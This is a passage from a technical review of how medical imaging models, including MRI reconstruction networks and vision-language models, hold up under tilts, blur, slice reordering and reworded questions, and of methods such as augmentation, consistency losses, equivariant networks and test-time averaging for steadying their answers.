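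Antun and colleagues (2020) tested reconstruction networks by searching for changes to the input that the eye can't see but that ruin the reconstruction. Jia, Hong and colleagues (2022) repeated this kind of attack on knee scans in *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations*, changing no pixel by more than 0.03 of one grey level on a scale of 255. The squared error, as a share of the reference image's total squared brightness, rose from 0.0013 to 0.4952.

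The error reached 0.6824 under transformations that nobody had optimised to cause harm, including rotation. Structural similarity, a second measure that is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.944 to 0.758 for the transformed inputs and to 0.439 for the attack. The transformations therefore did more damage as measured by error, but the attack did more as measured by structural similarity.

Jia and colleagues describe the networks as vulnerable to transformations "even to a small degree", but the rotation they show is 180 degrees. They also rotated the rough image calculated from the measurements, which differs from rotating the patient because the coils stay in place when a patient turns. If the coil sensitivities that the network uses weren't rotated with the image, the inputs no longer matched, and that mismatch may have caused some of the error. The result is a reason for caution about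 unfamiliar inputs, but it is weak evidence about how the networks handle a knee that lies 5 degrees off. Training on transformed and attacked images reduced the error on transformed inputs to about 0.02 but raised the error on ordinary scans from 0.0013 to 0.0030.

In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2024) tested how well these networks perform under real changes of scanner and body part. They trained three kinds of network on 13 datasets and tested them on four others, which differed in ways such as manufacturer, anatomy and type of scan. Networks trained on all 13 datasets did better on all four than networks trained only on fastMRI, the largest single source, and did just as well on fastMRI itself. On one of the four new datasets, the best network came close to a network trained on that dataset, but there was often still a gap between the two approaches.

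Long training widened the gap. In one case, a network trained on brain scans improved on knee scans for the first 15 passes through the data and then got worse, while its results on brain scans kept improving slightly. A developer who checked only familiar images would keep training without noticing the decline.

Lin and Heckel also tested whether a network trained only on healthy people would erase signs of disease from the images it reconstructs. They trained some networks on 4,500 brain images without abnormalities and others on those images plus 2,500 with abnormalities. Both groups reconstructed abnormal areas about equally well, including areas that covered 1 percent of the image or less. This is reassuring, although structural similarity within an area doesn't show whether a radiologist would reach the same diagnosis.

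These findings do not refute the 2020 tests. Lin and Heckel state that they study changes between datasets, not worst-case changes, so a network could do well on a new scanner and still fail under an attack. Sensitivity to a new scanner is also not unique to neural networks. Lin and Heckel cite work from 2021 in which MRI reconstruction methods lost similar amounts of quality on unfamiliar data whether or not they had learned from examples.

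A hospital that uses a diagnostic model needs to know whether the reconstruction changes the diagnosis. With fully measured MRI data, a tester can check this directly by reconstructing each image once from all the frequencies and once from a quarter of them, running the diagnostic model on both versions, and counting how often its answer changes. The tester should count small lesions separately, because a network that smooths away a spot a few pixels wide hardly changes the error averaged over the whole image.

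## Testing vision-language models on altered scans

A vision-language model writes an answer to a typed question about an image. One model can handle a chest radiograph, a retinal photograph and a stack of MRI slices, and many of the models that researchers test are general products such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The flip rate (the share of cases whose answer changes under a transformation) also applies to these models, but it is harder to measure because the answer is text, may have no underlying score, and can change even when the image hasn't.

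### Two answers to one image

The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the text so far, then adds one token and repeats. An early difference can therefore affect the rest of the answer. In an example from *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a model called Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for two nearly identical pictures of a robot until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and it then predicted different actions.

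A setting called temperature controls the choice among tokens. If zᵢ is the model's raw value for token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable token, which in theory gives the same text every time. Output from commercial services still varies at that setting, according to the AI company Thinking Machines' essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round intermediate results, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one is picked. The order can change with the number of requests a service processes together, and Willison quotes a passage from the essay that identifies this varying load as the main cause. Some services don't offer the setting. *Institution-Specific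 LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects it when called through Amazon's Bedrock service.

A model's answers about the same image can vary widely between runs. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) tested three commercial models on questions about tubes and catheters in chest radiographs, using each provider's default temperature, and ran 50 of the radiographs three times. Agreement between runs ranged from a kappa of 0.20, barely better than chance, to 0.85. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones*, a study of dental radiographs, ChatGPT gave the same answer in every repetition for 62.5 percent of images and Gemini for 37.5 percent. A tester who ran each original and each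 tilted copy only once would have attributed much of this disagreement to the tilt.

A model that only writes "no pneumonia" gives no score, so a hospital has no threshold to adjust for a new scanner. Testers can make a rough score by asking the same question ten times and counting the positive answers. They also need a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing, since "no pneumonia" and "the lungs are clear of infection" differ only in wording. Multiple-choice questions make this easier, but they are less like how a doctor would use the model.

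Güzel and colleagues got no usable reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 122 of 5,000 radiographs, mostly because the model refused to review a medical file. Refusals and replies of "unsure" need their own category in the results, because leaving them out would make a model that starts refusing tilted images look more stable than it is.

### The rerun control

The necessary control is to run the unchanged image several times and subtract the background flip rate. Five runs of one image form ten pairs. If four runs say "pneumonia" and one says "normal", the answers differ in four of the ten pairs, so the background for that image is 40 percent. The tester averages this over all images and compares it with the share of original-and-altered pairs whose answers differ:

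extra flips = (flip rate between original and altered) − (flip rate between reruns of the original)

If 14 percent of answers differ after a tilt and 8 percent differ between reruns, the tilt accounts for about 6 percentage points.

This subtraction can miss an effect on images that the model already finds doubtful. Suppose the model calls an original positive in half its runs and the tilted copy positive every time. Original and tilted answers differ half the time, but so do two runs of the original, and the subtraction gives zero. Rerunning the altered copy as well solves the problem. Let p be the probability of a positive answer on the original and q the probability on the copy. Subtracting the average of the two backgrounds leaves

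[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

which is zero only when the alteration makes no difference to the chance of a positive answer. In the example it is 0.25.

A test that counts an image as flipped if any of K altered copies gets a different answer also needs K reruns of the original, counted the same way. If each rerun has an independent 1 percent chance of giving a different answer, about 14 percent of images will flip at least once in 15 reruns. The tester should also mix originals and altered copies in the same session, because a model update between separate runs would look like an effect of the alteration. Two of the three model names that Güzel and colleagues used pointed to whichever version the provider was serving at the time.

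### Small tilts in VISFLIP

Jung and colleagues built VISFLIP, a benchmark that uses subtle image changes to test models on questions about physics, robots and medical images. The medical questions come from a public collection that includes X-rays, CT scans, endoscopy images and retinal photographs. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, which was sensible because changing the image could not affect those answers.

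The tests altered the medical images in three ways. The window-level change varies contrast and gamma (which lightens or darkens the mid-greys) between 0.80 and 1.25 times the original. Defocus blurs the picture, with a different kind of blur for lenses than for X-ray and CT. Detector rotation turns the image 1.5 to 4 degrees in either direction, close to what a slightly crooked detector might produce. To avoid black triangles in the corners, the software fills them by mirroring the neighbouring tissue and then crops to the centre, but any mirrored tissue that survives the crop is also an artefact. The software rotates the image after shrinking it, so the blur from interpolation stays in the picture and may cause some of the flips in the models' answers.

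For each question, the program drew random versions of an alteration until it had found one that changed the answer (a flip) and one that didn't. It gave up after 15 draws without a flip, or after 50 draws in total. Under rotation, it found a flip for 110 of 192 test questions with Qwen3-VL-8B (57 percent) and for 126 of 200 with Gemma-3-12B (63 percent). These percentages don't measure how often a single tilt changes an answer, because the program could try many tilts on each question. If every question were equally likely to flip, a rate of about 5.5 percent per tilt would produce 57 percent over 15 draws. Questions differ, so the true rate for one random tilt is probably higher than 5.5 percent, but it can't be calculated from this search, which was designed to collect examples.

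Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the flips in these two models. The researchers ran them on their own computers with settings that remove randomness, and when they repeated one complete part of the experiment, all 1,040 answers matched the originals.

The study's best-known figures are flip rates of 9.6 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Both were measured on physics questions, not medical scans, with pictures made lighter or darker by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.6. Each question had 15 altered copies and counted as flipped if the model's answer changed on any of them.

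These two models had no rerun control, so chance could account for many of their flips. If chance differences were spread evenly over the questions, a rate of 0.7 percent per run would be enough to produce the 9.6 percent, and 1.6 percent per run would produce the 21.7 percent. Of GPT-5.5's 41 flips, 31 were on questions that also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B, when about 20 would be expected if the two were unrelated. This shows that some questions are unstable for several models, but random variation would also be greatest on hard questions, so the overlap doesn't establish whether the alterations or chance caused the flips.

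Some flips changed a correct answer to a wrong one rather than just rewording it. Claude Opus 4.8 got 8.2 percent of the questions wrong on the original scans. Even if all of those answers flipped, at least 13.5 percent of questions had a correct answer on the original and a wrong one on some altered copy. The same calculation gives at least 2.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

### Steering the model back to its first answer

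Jung and colleagues also propose a repair called FlipDir, which changes the model's hidden states as it generates text. A hidden state, h, is the long list of numbers that each layer of the network holds at each token. The researchers collected pairs of original and altered images with different answers and calculated the difference between the two hidden states at the end of the question. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the eight directions that best summarise these differences. In one robot-picture test, these eight directions accounted for about half the total squared difference, compared with under 5 percent for random numbers.

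While the model writes an answer to a new image, the method shrinks the part of h that lies along those directions:

h′ = h − αUUᵀh

Here U contains the eight directions and α sets the strength, with 1 removing that part completely. The original image is no longer needed.

Doing this at every token would disturb answers that were already stable, so the method acts only when the model is undecided. Steering starts when the gap between the two most probable tokens falls below 0.3 and stops when it rises above 0.7. The gap was below 0.3 for 93.0 percent of tokens where the original and altered images led to different choices, and for 11.7 percent of the others. But the others were far more numerous, so by Jung and colleagues' counts, the choices differed at only about one in five tokens with a gap below 0.3, and the rest needed no correction.

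For detector rotation, the results were these:

| Model | Changed answers restored | Stable answers kept, tilted images | Answers kept, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.4% | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.7% | 83.2% | 84.5% |

The method therefore changed about a fifth of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on images that nobody had altered. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many answers would have flipped without it. If a share x of tilted images would flip, F is the share of those that steering restores and N is the share of stable answers it keeps, steering breaks even when

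xF = (1 − x)(1 − N)

For Qwen3-VL-8B, x is 24 percent. Suppose tilts flip 100 of 1,000 answers in a hospital. Steering would restore 56 of them but change about 164 of the other 900, raising the number of changed answers from 100 to about 208. It would therefore make this model less consistent. This assumes that the test results carry over to the hospital's images, but the gap is wide enough to allow for some difference.

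Jung and colleagues combine the three percentages into a harmonic mean. Their method beat the best alternative on this measure in all 18 tests, by 2.8 points on average. The mean gives restored answers the same weight no matter how rare flips are, and an answer counts as restored if it returns to the first answer, even if that was wrong. The researchers also tuned their method separately for each model and alteration, while two of the three competing methods ran with their recommended settings, which may explain part of the lead. The method needs access to the hidden states, so a hospital can't use it on a model it reaches only through a company's service.

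### Severity set by image similarity

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of image damage, with 40 perturbations. Twelve apply to any image, and 28 imitate faults of particular imaging techniques, such as metal streaks in CT or bubbles in endoscopy. The study used 500 samples to test five vision-language models on answering medical questions, writing captions and finding structures in an image.

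On the questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0 percent, but lost 36.1 points on damaged ones. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0 percent and lost about 6 points. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, lost only 3.1 points. Taken at face value, these results would make the best model on clean images one of the worst on damaged ones.

Gemini's loss of 36.1 points is hard to reconcile with another result in the same study. Cui and colleagues report that the most harmful perturbations in the question task, two kinds of blur, lowered scores by around 8 points. Even if the other two models lost nothing, the losses of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma would bring the five-model average to 9 points, and an average over all perturbations can't exceed the loss from the worst one. The two figures must therefore cover different models or levels of severity. Refusals or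 unreadable replies could also have contributed to Gemini's loss, and the study reports no reruns of clean images, so it's more credible that Gemini's score fell than that it fell by 36.1 points.

To make the levels of different perturbations comparable, Cui and colleagues set them by structural similarity (SSIM). Level 1 covers values from 0.90 to 0.98, and level 5 covers 0.50 to 0.59. For two versions x and y of a small window of the image, the measure is

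SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance between the two versions, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The value for the whole picture is the average over all windows. A program can then search for the amount of noise, blur or rotation that gives the required value, without clinical data or a radiologist.

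Pixel similarity is convenient to use but a poor guide to clinical importance. Halving the brightness gives a similarity of about 0.64 wherever there is tissue, if the constants are ignored. That counts as level 4, yet Cao and colleagues' bone age model performed almost as well on hand radiographs at half brightness. By contrast, erasing a nodule 10 pixels wide from an image of 512 by 512 pixels affects only about 0.15 percent of the windows. The similarity would stay near 0.998, milder than level 1, although the correct diagnosis would have changed.

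SSIM is especially poorly suited to rotation. It compares pixels at the same position, so it falls as soon as the ribs shift, even though a radiologist would see the same chest. Once the ribs no longer overlap their original positions, further rotation may lower SSIM very little, so a slightly crooked image can have a value close to that of one stored sideways. The angle needed to reach a given SSIM also depends on the image, because fine texture stops matching after a smaller turn than a smooth organ does. Cui and colleagues publish the SSIM bands but no angles, so readers can't compare their rotation levels with the tilts in a hospital's archive. SSIM is more useful as a rough check that the program has done what the tester intended.

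### How fine-tuning affected the losses

Developers often adapt a general model to a task by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters, while LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which takes less computation. Cui and colleagues used LoRA to train MedGemma to draw a box around a named structure. It succeeded in 65.4 percent of clean images and 22.3 percent of altered ones, and a newer version, MedGemma 1.5, fell from 69.2 to 29.0 percent. Image compression and noise did the most damage. Neither moves the anatomy, so misplaced reference boxes can't explain most of the drop.

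Without fine-tuning, MedGemma had lost only 3.1 points on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning improves a skill but makes the model less robust. But the tasks also differ, because a slightly misplaced box counts as wrong, while a vague impression of the image may be enough to answer a multiple-choice question.

Their experiment with two models that outline structures is a fairer comparison because every version did the same task. The measure was the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the total area the two cover together. On altered scans, this score fell by an average of 0.025 for the fully fine-tuned versions and 0.048 for the LoRA versions. Most of the gap came from one model, SAM-Med2D. Under the general perturbations, it lost 0.019 with full fine-tuning and 0.051 with LoRA, while the other model, MedSAM, lost 0.021 and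 0.025. LoRA therefore isn't equally fragile in every model, and a developer who chooses it to save computing time should repeat the stress test on the adapted version.

### The order of the slices and the wording of the question

A vision-language model receives an MRI scan as a series of slices, which can vary in a way that a single radiograph can't. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the brain scans of 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a cancer that had spread there from elsewhere. Laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The models could answer with either disease or "unsure".

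The researchers changed the order of the slices without altering the slices themselves. In separate tests they named the two diseases in the opposite order or reworded the instructions. They used two types of scan. T1 scans with contrast show the active part of the tumour well, and T2 scans show the swelling around it. The last four columns give the flip rates:

| Model | Scan | Correct at first | Slices reversed | Slices shuffled | Diseases swapped | Reworded |
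|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T1 | 80.0% | 11.1% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T2 | 63.3% | 21.1% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | T1 | 72.2% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | T2 | 52.2% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T1 | 60.0% | 7.8% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T2 | 45.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | T1 | 63.6% | 23.9% | 19.3% | 59.1% | 19.3% |
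| MedGemma-27B | T2 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 67.8% | 27.8% |

Reversal is the most realistic of the slice changes, since a stack can run from the top of the head down or from the bottom up. Shuffling is a harsher test that puts the slices in an order no scanner would produce. The figures are imprecise because the study had only 90 patients. The 95 percent intervals for reversed T2 slices overlap, at 13 to 30 percent for Gemini and 8 to 22 percent for GPT-5.4, so the study doesn't show which model is more stable.

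Khoramfar and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but report no reruns of the unchanged scans. The lack of reruns matters most for the commercial models. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy differed by 7 points between the best and worst of five identical requests. The task was different, but variation of that size would account for much of what the table shows for Gemini.

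The background rate of flipped answers can't account for MedGemma's response to the swapped names. The mildest change for that model, moving the tumour slices to the end, flipped 13.6 percent of T1 answers and 26.7 percent of T2 answers. The background rate is unlikely to be much higher than that, so the order in which the question named the diseases probably accounts for more than 40 percentage points. Accuracy alone could fail to reveal this effect. A model that always chose the first disease named would be right for 45 of the 90 patients in either order, even though swapping the names would change every answer.

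MedGemma was the least steady model here, although it was the steadiest on questions in Cui and colleagues' test. The studies may have used different versions of the model, and one measured lost accuracy while the other counted changed answers. A good result under blur or noise is weak evidence of how sensitive a model is to slice order or wording, so a hospital should test the exact question and slice order it plans to use.

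When GPT-5.4 received the T2 slices in reverse order, it changed its diagnosis for 13 patients, and the researchers classified 10 of these flips as corrections. Accuracy would have risen from 52 to 60 percent, and a report without flip rates would show only that improvement. The reversal also changed which side of the brain GPT-5.4 said the tumour was on in 20.5 percent of T2 cases, although every slice still showed it on the same side.

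When the models were asked which slices showed the tumour, their choices matched the experts' about equally well before and after each change, even when the diagnosis flipped. A doctor would therefore have learned little about whether a model's diagnosis was stable by checking that it had cited the right slices.

Khoramfar and colleagues also removed every slice that showed the tumour or its swelling, so that "unsure" became the right answer. On T1 scans, MedGemma still named a disease for 76.1 percent of patients and Gemini for 58.9 percent. This test is useful alongside any flip test, because a model that ignored the images would have a flip rate of zero under every rotation.

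### An upside-down liver

BiomedCLIP, a related kind of model, scores how well a caption fits an image instead of writing an answer. A user can classify an image by comparing the scores for several captions. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) turned one image of a liver abscess upside down, and its similarity to the correct caption fell from 0.4587 to 0.3061. Their method for tracing which parts of the image matter showed that the words "right lobe" no longer matched the liver and that numbers printed on the image had become the main contributor to the score.

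They conclude that BiomedCLIP severely lacks robustness to spatial changes, but one picture can't establish that. They suggest that the model had learned only from images in a standard position, but they didn't test this by training on rotated ones. The one-third fall in similarity also doesn't show that a diagnosis would change, because the correct caption would still rank first if the similarity to every competing caption fell just as far. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) provides broader evidence. It compares models that match chest radiographs to their reports, and all of them found the right report less often as the rotation increased.

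## Making a model's answers more stable

Rymarski and colleagues suspected that BiomedCLIP failed on an upside-down image because its training images were all in a standard position. Most developers first try to fix this by adding rotated images to the training data. If answers still change too often, they can penalize inconsistent answers during training, build symmetry into the network, or average the scores of several copies of each image. A hospital that has bought a finished product can't retrain it, but it can correct images before they reach the model and send doubtful ones to a doctor. It can also average scores if the product allows repeated runs.

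### Augmentation

Augmentation alters the training images at random and keeps their labels. An image of a chest with pneumonia may be tilted by 4 degrees in one round of training and darkened in the next, but it is labeled pneumonia both times. The network therefore has to rely on features that survive both changes. Training takes longer, but the finished model runs as fast as one trained without augmentation.

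A modest share of altered images can be enough. In an experiment with chest radiographs of young children, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, researchers trained ten networks to recognise pneumonia. They then retrained each network after replacing a fifth of the training images with altered versions. These are the average error rates when every test image had the same kind of alteration:

| Alteration | Trained on originals only | A fifth of training images altered |
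|---|---|---|
| Noise | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Contrast | 14.7% | 12.6% |
| Rotation by up to 90° | 33.0% | 18.4% |
| Tilt out of the image plane | 26.1% | 15.7% |
| Blur | 33.5% | 14.0% |

The retrained networks were wrong on 12 to 15 percent of unaltered images, compared with 15 percent before, so they became more stable without losing accuracy. But altering the contrast of every training image doubled the error on unaltered images to 30 percent. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels and contained little of the detail that a radiologist uses, so these percentages are a poor guide to performance on full-size radiographs.

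Butoi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *FleXray*, used a much larger augmentation program to train a model that outlines 60 bones and organs in X-ray images. Few radiographs come with such outlines, but many CT scans do. The researchers therefore computed radiographs from CT scans by adding up the attenuation along each ray from an imaginary X-ray tube to a detector, and they projected the outlines in the same way. They measured the overlap between the model's outline A and the reference outline B as

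Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 1 for a perfect match. They tested on 1,458 real X-ray images from eight collections that they had kept out of training. The average overlap rose as they added augmentation:

| Augmentation during training | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.353 |
| Random density for each organ | 0.438 |
| Random density, and black and white inverted in half the images | 0.650 |
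| Complete program, with rotation, shifts, scaling, contrast, noise and more | 0.870 |

The starting figure of 0.438 is probably too low. Every version in this comparison averaged its answers over 16 copies of each test image, and the program inverted about half of them. A network never trained on inverted images would probably do badly on them, which would lower its average. Some of the gain to 0.650 may therefore come from the test procedure.

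The value of each component also depends on what else is in the program. Random organ density raised the overlap by 0.085 when it was the only augmentation, but removing it from the complete program lowered the average overlap by only 0.007. The benefit was larger for patients with pneumonia, whose lungs are denser than healthy ones. Of 711 images with pneumonia, the number with a lung overlap below 0.85 fell from 122 to 50.

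Augmentation couldn't make up for missing anatomy. Most of the CT scans didn't include the hands, and the overlap on wrist images was 0.004. Adding 535 real radiographs of limbs, which accounted for only 4 percent of the training steps, raised it to 0.946.

Computing radiographs from CT also lets developers turn the patient relative to the beam, which they cannot imitate by editing a finished radiograph. Butoi and colleagues randomly varied the viewing angle and the distance from the tube to the detector, then tested the model on 213 pelvic X-ray images of two cadavers, taken from known angles. The average overlap was 0.925 when the view was 5 to 10 degrees from frontal and 0.888 at 35 to 40 degrees. Overlap was lower for the lower spine, falling from 0.840 within 15 degrees of frontal to 0.751 beyond 25 degrees. The study tested images of only two bodies and measured accuracy, not how often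 an answer changed. For CT models, developers could train on simulated low-dose scans like those in Highton and colleagues' stress test.

### Choosing the training ranges

The archive measurements used to set stress-test ranges can also guide the training ranges. A very wide range isn't always better. Butoi and colleagues rotated a quarter of their training images by up to 90 degrees in either direction. Only one in 18 of those rotations is smaller than 5 degrees, so about 1.4 percent of the training images have the slight tilt that a crooked detector produces. That range suits a model for X-ray images from any source. For a hospital whose detectors tilt by up to 5 degrees, rotating training images by up to 10 degrees either way would keep half of the rotations within the everyday range and leave some margin beyond it.

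The alterations must also preserve the label. Butoi and colleagues mirrored half of their images, which is safe because their model doesn't distinguish the left thigh bone from the right. They also stamped an L or R in a random position on a quarter of the images, which makes the letter useless as a clue. A developer who fine-tunes the model for another task should keep using the altered copies, whichever method they choose.

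Augmentation can make a model more stable without making it more accurate. In *A deep learning approach for automated scoring of the Rey–Osterrieth complex figure*, Langer, Weber and colleagues (2024) trained networks to score a memory test in which patients copy a complicated drawing and later redraw it from memory. The drawing has 18 parts, each worth up to 2 points. Augmentation reduced the average error from 1.22 to 1.16 points in a network that sorted each part into score categories, and did not improve one that predicted the points directly. The researchers think it helped so little because their collection of more than 20,000 drawings was already varied enough. But augmentation made the model much better at scoring drawings that were rotated or seen from a different perspective, a benefit that tests on ordinary drawings alone would have missed.

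### Why the training transformations make a weak test

Langer and colleagues found no clear benefit for changes in brightness and contrast, which their augmentation didn't target. This is common, because training doesn't require the network to give correct answers on types of alteration it wasn't shown. In the pneumonia experiment, networks trained on adversarial noise still got 31.7 percent of rotated images wrong, compared with 33.0 percent for networks trained only on the originals. On blurred images, they did slightly worse than the networks trained only on the originals.

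*Iterations on a Classic* shows how a test can miss this problem. The researchers trained a bone age model on 12,611 hand radiographs with random flips, rotations, shifts, scaling, grey-value changes and added noise. For the stress test, they ran the same augmentation program on 1,425 other radiographs. The average error was 5.6 months, which they compared with the 6.8 months published for the winner of the 2017 contest.

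Because the model was tested on new hands, the result is good evidence that it handles alterations of the kinds and sizes it trained on. The training program didn't include the inverted images, added side markers or lower resolution in Santomartino and colleagues' stress test, so the result provides little evidence of how the model would handle those. Cao and colleagues' model, for example, handled half turns but not inversion. *Iterations on a Classic* also gives only one error figure, so readers can't compare the model's results with and without the alterations.

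A more informative test includes some kinds of alteration that were left out of training. A team might train with rotation, brightness and noise, and then also test with blur, compression and lower resolution. It can also test angles beyond the training range, and it should include real repeat images if it has any. If the model fails on blur and the team adds blur to training, blur no longer tests how the model handles unfamiliar changes, so the team needs a new unfamiliar alteration to test with.

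### Penalising different answers to one patient

Ordinary augmentation moves the score of each altered copy towards the correct label, but it never compares the copies with each other. If a case is too difficult for the network to learn, the original and the tilted copy may both stay far from the label and far apart. A consistency loss adds a penalty for the gap. With s(x) for the score, y for the label and ℓ for the usual measure of error, the quantity that training minimises becomes

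L = ℓ(s(x), y) + λ[s(x) − s(Tx)]²

where T is a random transformation and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the original scores 0.45 and the tilted copy 0.27, the penalty is λ × 0.18², or 0.032λ.

The penalty doesn't use the label, so developers can apply it to the many archived images that nobody has labelled. They can also replace the artificial copy with a second real image of the same patient. Young and colleagues suggest training on several pictures of each skin lesion, taken in different ways. Such pairs include real changes that are hard to program.

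If λ is too large, the network can reduce the penalty by giving every patient nearly the same score, which makes the scores consistent but useless. Developers need to monitor sensitivity and specificity as they raise λ. Jia and colleagues' MRI networks showed a related trade-off between stability and accuracy on ordinary scans.

The squared gap is also only loosely related to the flip rate. With a threshold of 0.31, a drop in score from 0.90 to 0.70 changes no answer but adds 0.04λ to the penalty. A drop from 0.32 to 0.30 changes the answer but adds only 0.0004λ, a hundredth as much. Training can therefore greatly reduce the penalty by steadying scores that were never near the threshold. Developers can give more weight to patients near the threshold, but they should still compare flip rates with and without the penalty. Shu, Chiu and colleagues note in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in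 CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) that researchers have used consistency methods mainly to improve robustness and to learn from partly labelled data, and seldom to find errors.

### Networks with built-in symmetry

Augmentation only encourages a network to give the same answer after a rotation. For some rotations, the design can guarantee it. The simplest way is to run any model f on every turned version of the image and average the results. If G is the set of turns and |G| the number of turns in it, the new score is

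f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G

Take G as the four turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and suppose the model gives the four versions 0.52, 0.28, 0.31 and 0.25. The average is 0.34. If the same radiograph arrives on its side, the program produces the same four pictures in a different order, and the average is still 0.34. For any turn h in G,

f̄(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ f(ghx) = f̄(x)

because following every turn in the set with one more quarter turn only reorders the set.

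If the radiograph is tilted by 7 degrees, the program runs the model on the image at 7, 97, 187 and 277 degrees. None of these images is among the original four, so the scores can all differ. If they are 0.40, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.21, the average falls from 0.34 to 0.28, and at a threshold of 0.31 the answer changes from positive to negative. The formula doesn't limit how much the average can change.

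Using more turns narrows the gaps between them. With N equally spaced turns, any tilt is at most 180/N degrees from the nearest turn, which is 45 degrees for four turns and 2.5 degrees for 72. But using 72 turns requires running the model 72 times, and most of the turns need interpolation, which makes the symmetry only approximate.

An equivariant network builds the same symmetry into its layers. In Cohen and Welling's design, each filter comes in four rotated versions. For the earlier patch with a bright right-hand column, the four versions of the edge filter give 3, 0, −3 and 0. After a quarter turn of the patch, they give 0, 3, 0 and −3. These are the same values in a different order, so the maximum is still 3. If the network takes the maximum or average over the four versions only at the end, earlier layers can still use the arrangement of features. Each learned filter needs about four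 times as much computation, which developers can offset by using fewer filters.

A layer that keeps only even-numbered positions can break the guarantee. In an image 224 pixels wide, with positions numbered from 0 to 223, a quarter turn moves position i to 223 − i along one axis, so even positions become odd. The layer then keeps different parts of the image before and after the turn. A tester can check for this by running the network on a few images, each rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The scores for each image should agree apart from rounding.

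The design suits images without a natural upright, such as those of moles and slices of tissue. In other images, orientation carries information that the model should keep. A network that ignores mirroring can't identify which lung has collapsed or detect that a patient's heart is on the right. Ignoring rotation loses less information, because the organs keep their arrangement relative to each other. In an upside-down chest image, the base of the lung is still next to the diaphragm. But the direction of gravity can matter too. Free fluid sinks and free air rises, so when a patient lies on one side, the lower edge of the picture shows where to look for fluid. For chest radiographs, turning each image upright and then requiring stable answers within a few degrees of rotation makes more sense than building in symmetry under half turns.

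Developers can also repair the loss of shift equivariance that Azulay and Weiss traced to layers that discard positions. They blur the responses slightly before discarding any, so that a structure centred on a discarded position still contributes to its neighbours. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) used this blurring, and a related method that removes fine detail by Fourier transform, to clear a grid pattern from maps that show which parts of a radiograph influenced the answer. They didn't test whether answers became steadier under shifts or tilts.

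Their results still help show how much these methods reduce performance. In pneumonia detection with a ResNet-50 network, accuracy fell negligibly, from 80.5 percent to between 79 and 80. In a harder task with 14 findings, the largest network's sensitivity fell from 44.8 to 40.7 percent with blurring and to 31.5 percent with the Fourier method. The AUROC changed much less, so a lower decision threshold might recover some of the lost sensitivity.

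### Averaging over several copies

Test-time augmentation needs no retraining. The program makes several altered copies of the new image, runs the model on each and combines the answers, usually by averaging. The group average is a special case in which the copies form a complete set of turns. For everyday tilts, a few small angles are a more natural choice. Suppose a patient has two radiographs, the second with the detector slightly crooked, and the threshold is 0.31:

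| Radiograph | As stored | −4° | −2° | +2° | +4° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Using only the stored images, the model classifies the patient as positive and then as negative. Both averages are above the threshold, so the classification stays the same when it is based on them.

Averaging works best when the copies err independently, which they rarely do, because they all come from one picture. If a single score varies with standard deviation σ and the correlation between copies is ρ, the average of K copies varies by

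σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

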